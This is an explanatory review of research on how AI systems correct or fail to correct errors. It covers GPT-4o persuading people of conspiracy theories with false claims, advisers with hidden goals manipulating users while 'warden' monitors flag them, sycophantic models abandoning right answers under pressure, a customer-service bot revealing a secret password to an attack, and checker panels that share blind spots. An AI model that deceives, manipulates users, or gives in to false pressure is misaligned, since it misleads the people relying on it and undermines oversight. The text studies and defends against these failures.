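More capable models can argue persuasively for a falsehood as well as against it. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked each person to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for or against it. People rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. These are the average changes with three versions of GPT-4o:

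| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

About 91% of the theories were false, but with the first two versions, arguments for the false side persuaded people about as well as arguments for the true side. In those experiments, people also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger. Across all four experiments, however, people rated the AI slightly higher when it argued against the theory, provided it had followed its instructions. The apparent strength of an argument is therefore a poor guide to whether its conclusion is true.

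The instruction to be accurate left the true side almost unchanged but weakened the false side by about two thirds, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. But even the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the theory, because a model can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. For example, someone could defend the false claim that February 1900 had 29 days by pointing out that 1900 is divisible by 4 and that 1896 and 1904 were leap years. A checker that examined each of these supporting facts separately would find no error.

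Participants who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation, in which the model corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant who was unsure whether the government used aircraft trails to control behaviour went from 49% confidence to 99% after the first conversation, and to 10% after the correction. These corrections had an unusual advantage because participants also learned that the AI had misled them on purpose. The corrections also came immediately, so the results do not show how well a correction works once someone has believed a falsehood for months.

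### Private warnings from another model

A correction can also arrive during the misleading conversation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people talk to an AI adviser and then decide which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, which business plan to present, and how much access to their files to give a coding assistant. In half the conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. For some participants, a weaker model called a warden read the conversation and sent them private notes warning of possible manipulation.

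The dishonest advisers got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios and 19 in the hiring scenario, where it could be due to chance.

The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the investment scenario, it correctly told one participant to stay with the best fund when a dishonest adviser kept pushing a different one. But it also warned a participant about an honest adviser who kept recommending the best fund. Both warnings treated persistence as the sign of manipulation, but honest advisers can be persistent too.

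Whether a warden improves decisions overall depends on how many advisers are dishonest. If the share is $d$ and all decisions matter equally, the warden prevents more bad decisions than it causes when

$$35.0\,d > 8.6\,(1-d)$$

which means that more than about 20% of advisers must be dishonest. In ordinary use the share is probably much lower, so a warden that is always on could do more harm than good. The calculation may overstate the harm, however. When the warden objected to an honest request for access to a folder, people usually offered the specific files instead, which counted as a failure for the adviser but may have been a sensible decision.

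### What helps readers judge a correction

Readers seem best protected against a false correction when they can check it against an outside source. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people in Si and colleagues' experiment did better with only the Wikipedia passages than with only its explanation. Those who saw both fell in between, so providing sources does not ensure that readers will rely on them. When people who saw both correctly rejected a wrong explanation, they drew on the passages in 63.5% of cases.

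Without the passages, readers had to find the fault in the explanation itself. The most common clue was a contradiction, which accounted for 40.7% of their correct judgements. For example, one explanation rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York City. A rebuttal that gives reasons at least offers readers a chance to notice such a mistake. Better models probably contradict themselves less often, so this clue may be less useful now.

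Showing readers arguments for and against a claim made them less dependent on the model, but also less able to benefit when it was right. Many readers chose the side that seemed more convincing, and GPT-3.5 could invent evidence for either. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. The explanation supporting the claim repeated this, while the one against it correctly ranked him fifth. A reader who did not know the answer could not tell which was right without a source.

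Specific warnings may work better than general ones. Wachowiak and colleagues compared full notes, which explained the suspected manipulation and suggested an action, with a bare statement of risk. Dishonest advisers' success rate was 23 points lower with the full notes. But language models stood in for the participants in this comparison, and they generally followed the warden's advice more closely than people did. Nobody has yet shown the same difference with human readers.

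Who people think wrote a correction can affect how carefully they read it. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compares people's ratings of comments with and without a logical fallacy. A fallacy lowered the average rating by 1.47 points when the comment had no label, by 1.28 when it was labelled as AI-written, and by 0.42 when it was labelled as human-written. Readers therefore overlooked or forgave more bad reasoning when they were told a person had written the comment. If the same is true of corrections, labelling a machine's critique honestly should reduce scrutiny only slightly, while presenting it as a person's work could make its errors harder to catch.

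Readers may also judge differently if they form an opinion before they see the critique. Psychologists call the tendency of an early judgement to pull later ones towards it anchoring. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of peer review in which an AI writes a critique of a paper but gives no score. Human supervisors record what they agree with, what they dispute and what is missing before they reach their own judgement. In a trial with one paper, all four supervisors found this easier than ordinary reviewing, and two chose to consult the paper itself. That they found it easier is weak evidence that they reviewed well, since Si and colleagues' readers also worked faster with explanations, including the wrong ones. The trial was too small to measure anchoring. A larger one could use papers with known errors and critiques that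 are sometimes wrong, and have some reviewers write down their own view before they read the critique while others read the critique first.

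## When is automatic correction worth its risks?

Careful human review takes time, so many systems replace an answer without anyone comparing the old and new versions. Whether this is worth the risk depends on the recovery rate, the harm rate, and how much worse it is to spoil a right answer than to leave a wrong one uncorrected.

### Putting a price on harm

The break-even accuracy derived earlier treats one spoiled answer as cancelling one fixed answer. That is reasonable if all that matters is how many answers end up right. But other people may already have built on a right answer, and readers may check a "corrected" answer less carefully than a first draft. Let $\lambda$ be the number of fixed errors it takes to make up for one spoiled answer. If a share $a$ of the answers is right at first, revising all of them is worthwhile when

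$$(1-a)R > \lambda a H, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad a < \frac{R}{R+\lambda H}$$

For the example corrector, with $R = 40\%$ and $H = 5\%$, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 5 lowers the break-even accuracy from 89% to about 62%.

Revision also takes computation, and Zhang gives a version of the rule that accounts for this. If the computation for revising one answer offsets the value of $c$ fixed errors, the break-even accuracy becomes $(R-c)/(R+\lambda H)$. At $\lambda = 5$, raising $c$ from 0 to 0.05 lowers the break-even accuracy from 62% to 54%.

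Zhang's own experiments only cover $\lambda = 1$ with free computation. However, dividing the number of errors fixed by the number of right answers spoiled gives the highest $\lambda$ at which revising every answer would still pay:

| Model and task | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Highest $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 381 | 44 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 301 | 50 | 6.0 |
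| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 213 | 49 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 130 | 44 | 3.0 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 96 | 40 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 122 | 159 | 0.8 |

Revision raised accuracy in five of these six cases, but at $\lambda = 5$ it would be worthwhile in only two. One of the two is the Llama-3.1-8B result, which may partly reflect first answers that were cut off before they were complete.

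The same rule works for a single answer if the system can estimate how likely that answer is to be wrong. At $\lambda = 5$, the example corrector should revise only answers with more than a 38% chance of being wrong. This threshold assumes that the corrector's two rates are the same for doubtful answers as for the rest, which a designer would have to test.

### Checking more than once

A designer can also run the discriminator several times. Suppose each of eight independent checks catches an error with probability 40% and wrongly objects to a good answer with probability 5%. All eight miss an error with probability $0.6^8$, or 1.7%. But at least one of them objects to a good answer with probability $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34%. Requiring more objections reduces the false alarms and lets more errors through:

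| Objections needed to reject an answer | Errors that escape | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 34% |
| 2 | 11% | 6% |
| 3 | 32% | 0.6% |

Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, call their version of this "Repeated Checking with Regeneration". A generator writes an answer and $n$ copies of a checker vote on it. If at least $k$ approve, the system outputs the answer, and otherwise the generator writes a new one from scratch. If each checker approves a good answer with probability $\alpha_g$, that answer passes with probability

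$$p_g = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, \alpha_g^{\,i}\, (1-\alpha_g)^{n-i}$$

and the same formula gives $p_b$ for bad answers. If a share $b$ of the generator's answers is bad, and one check costs $c_r$ times as much as writing an answer, then

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{b\,p_b}{b\,p_b + (1-b)\,p_g}, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{1 + n c_r}{b\,p_b + (1-b)\,p_g}$$

where the cost is a multiple of the cost of one unchecked answer.

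Watts and Sokol tested this on an equation that GPT-4o-mini almost always solved at first. A scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer, and the model gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 replies. The checkers saw the problem and the final answer but not the user's objection. Using six checkers cut the share of wrong answers to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost. In a second test, a customer-service bot revealed a secret password in 22% of its replies to one attack. Six checkers reduced this to 3.2%, at what works out to about 11 times the original cost. Watts and Sokol say four approvals were needed, but their predictions match their formula for three.

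In the formula, failures fall exponentially as spending rises. For the equation, Watts and Sokol estimate that reducing failures to one in a trillion would cost 50 times as much as an unchecked answer, or 109 times if some wrong answers are harder to catch than others. Both estimates extrapolate from at most 100 sampled answers, too few to rule out a rare wrong answer that the checkers tend to accept.

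The proof requires that the answer the checkers approve most often is a good one. Otherwise, stricter checking makes the system worse. Suppose eight checkers have the leap-year rule wrong, and each independently approves the wrong answer for February 1900, "29 days", 90% of the time and the right answer, "28 days", 60% of the time. If all eight must approve, 43% of the wrong answers pass and only 1.7% of the right ones do.

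### When checkers share blind spots

Copies of the same model are not independent checkers. Suppose no copy can detect a fifth of all errors, and each check has a 40% chance of catching any other error. Eight checks then miss $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.017$, or about 21% of errors, instead of the 1.7% they would miss if they were independent. Sixteen checks still miss 20%, and they flag 56% of good answers at least once.

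Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher rate, 87%, for models that failed the same legal question. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

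Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts shared errors into a number of independent votes. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of $k$ judges, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, but the panel was right 72.0% of the time, practically the same as its best member. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. These figures may overstate the problem for plain factual errors, because many of the sentences were ones that people also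 disagree about.

Shared errors are a particular problem when a wrong answer looks convincing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had three language models grade the answers that a cheaper grading model had misgraded with the most confidence. The three models repeated the error in 96% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 50%, so a high confidence score is a poor reason to skip a check.

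*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that evidence from another kind of source can matter most when a panel is narrowly split, since one more vote can change the result. Reserving extra checks for such cases saves money but leaves unanimous mistakes uncorrected. A system can find those mistakes only with information that the models don't share, such as a test result or a retrieved document, or with a person who samples answers that every checker approved.

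### Right answers abandoned under challenge

A checker's objection can be wrong, and so can a user's. A model that gives up a right answer just because someone disagrees is showing a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured this alongside the opposite ability, changing a wrong answer when there is good reason to. After a right answer, the user proposed a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. After a wrong answer, the model received a note with evidence for the right one, presented either as a reference or as the user's opinion. The averages over four datasets were:

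| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers fixed with a reference note | Wrong answers fixed with the same note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Challenging a model's answer without giving evidence helps much less. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that when a user pushed back, two small models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. At these rates, even with $\lambda = 1$, challenging every answer helps only if the model is right less than about a quarter of the time.

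Newer and larger models differ widely. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged 11 commercial models and compared each reply with the model's reply to the same conversation without the challenge. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually recalculated when challenged. When it recalculated, it reached the right answer roughly 85% to 94% of the time under most of the polite challenges. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work. In one case it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a new wrong number. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Haiku abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

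A model's response also depends on how it is challenged. One test used moral questions and measured changes of verdict, not correctness. A confident opposite opinion moved GPT-5 mini's verdicts by 38 percentage points, while mild doubt moved them by 5. For Haiku, doubt had the larger effect. A designer who tests a model with only one wording could therefore badly misjudge how it will respond to a critic.

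Other models can apply the same pressure. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers. When the peers went from divided to unanimously wrong, the share of right answers that the models abandoned rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When the peers were unanimously right, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%. Part of the difference probably arises because the questions a model gets wrong are harder, and the peers gave no reasons to help with them.

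### What makes a model resist false challenges

Training models to keep right answers under pressure can also make them harder to correct, as with Self-Disagreement. After Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, it abandoned right answers 33 points less often on one fact-checking dataset, but it also accepted good evidence about 50 points less often. Training models both to keep right answers and to accept good evidence worked better, although each of the four models still failed to improve at both on at least one dataset.

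Prompts have the same drawback. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested six methods on 23 open models that faced unanimous groups of peers. On the broad-knowledge test MMLU, the best method from earlier work, which asks the model to reflect, raised the share of right answers kept against a wrong group by 7.9 points. It lowered the share of wrong answers fixed after a right group spoke up by 15.3 points. The trade is worthwhile only if

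$$7.9\,\lambda x > 15.3\,y$$

where $x$ is how often a right model faces a wrong group and $y$ how often a wrong model faces a right one. With $\lambda = 1$, false challenges would have to be almost twice as common as sound ones.

Reasoning through the question before answering was the only method that improved both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, and it did so only in MMLU subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. In those subjects, reasoning gives the model its own answer to compare with the group's claim. It doesn't do this for questions that depend on remembering an obscure fact, and there the usual trade-off between the two rates returned.

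Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found in *SycEval* that rebuttals with citations caused the most changes from right to wrong, so a system that lets a model change its answer only when an objection cites a source also has to check that the source exists and supports the objection. For questions that a model can work out, another safeguard is to have checkers judge the answer without seeing the challenge, as Watts and Sokol did.

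### False premises that pass without comment

A model can also do harm by failing to object. Asked whether February 1900 had 29 days, a model may well say no. Asked to write a cheerful caption for a calendar page showing 29 February 1900, it may simply write the caption. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested eight models on 300 false claims, first alone and then as part of an ordinary task. These are the results for four of them:

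| Model | Claims corrected when alone | Claims corrected within a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

Each of the eight models left between 19% and 90% of false claims uncorrected within a task, even though it had corrected the same claims when they were presented alone. The models therefore usually had the knowledge they needed. But the task prompts discouraged unrequested comments, so the models were partly following instructions. Chen and colleagues also created up to ten versions of each task, and typically needed between one and four tries to find one in which the model left the claim uncorrected. The failure rate for a single request may therefore be lower than the table suggests.

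Chen and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B's activations in the two conditions. When the false claim was part of a task, attention to it was about 40% lower in the early layers, and by the middle layers the model was already moving towards a different kind of reply. They then added a fixed pattern to the middle layers to push the model towards correcting. With this change, it corrected 58.2% of the false claims it had previously left uncorrected. The adjusted model might also "correct" true statements, which a benchmark of only false claims cannot detect. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

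*From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits a question into atomic claims, checks each one for errors and contradictions, and plans a correction before answering. In the paper's tests, errors in the question had lowered the accuracy of two small models by 30 to 60 points. The method improves accuracy, but when one model does all the checking from memory, it will still miss false claims that it believes.

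The problem is likely to be worse in a long automated task. One model's mistake becomes part of the next model's instructions, and a model asked to format a report may not check the numbers in it.

### Mutual review in teams of agents

A team of agents that review each other's work may not catch such mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the team built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below a limit, but no program could do both. Programs by teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than programs by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only 1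 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Agents mostly kept to their own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix the harm when they found it. Statistically, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap.

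Teams did best when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program and was allowed to change any part of it, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements. The study covers only Claude models, and it mainly measures how a team balances two conflicting goals, not how often it corrects factual errors. Still, a correction system could fail in the same way if each critic checks one paragraph and nobody checks whether the paragraphs agree.

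### Replace, flag or review?

Automatic correction also has large benefits. If a system fixes an error before anyone reads the answer, the error can't mislead a reader and nobody has to rebut it later. Automatic verdicts can also replace expensive human labels, as they did in the last rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2's training. A checker can examine more work than people have time to read, as Aletheia's verifier did with the Erdős problems.

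An intermediate option is to keep the original answer and show the proposed correction beside it. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers of which 90% are right, the corrector fixes 40 errors and spoils 45 right answers. At $\lambda = 5$, automatic replacement has a net value of $40 - 5 \times 45$, or −185 fixed errors. If readers see both versions and choose the right one 90% of the time, they accept 36 of the fixes and lose 4.5 right answers, for a net value of about +14. The net value is negative if they choose correctly less than 85% of the time. People who read GPT-3.5's arguments for both sides of a claim did worse than that, so a proposed correction should come with a source or test result that the reader can check.

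These considerations suggest different defaults for different kinds of work:

| Work | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code with thorough existing tests, or a formal proof of a statement that someone has checked | Replace | The new version has to pass an outside check, and the system can keep the old one if it fails |
| First drafts from a model that is often wrong, where the corrector has good sources | Replace, and keep the original | There are many errors to fix and few right answers to spoil |
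| Factual answers from a model that is usually right | Flag | Even a low harm rate can outweigh the recoveries |
| An objection from a user or another model, without evidence | Recheck separately, then flag | The objection may be false, and models often give in to it |
| Medical, legal or financial advice that someone will act on | Human review | One spoiled answer can cost more than many corrections are worth |
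| New research proofs in ordinary prose | Automatic filter, then human review | Most attempts may be wrong, and the checker can share the generator's mistakes |

Automatic labels for training need some human review too. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studies a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. It finds that a single verifier's mistakes are correlated across those answers, and that adding verifiers to a vote does not address this. People should therefore label some answers from every kind of question, including answers the verifier accepted.

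Choosing a default also requires reasonably precise estimates of both rates. Suppose a corrector is tested on 200 right answers and spoils ten, a measured harm rate of 5%. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. With $R = 40\%$ and $\lambda = 5$, the break-even accuracy would then range from 80% down to 50%. For a model that is right 65% of the time, 200 checked answers would therefore not be enough to choose a default.
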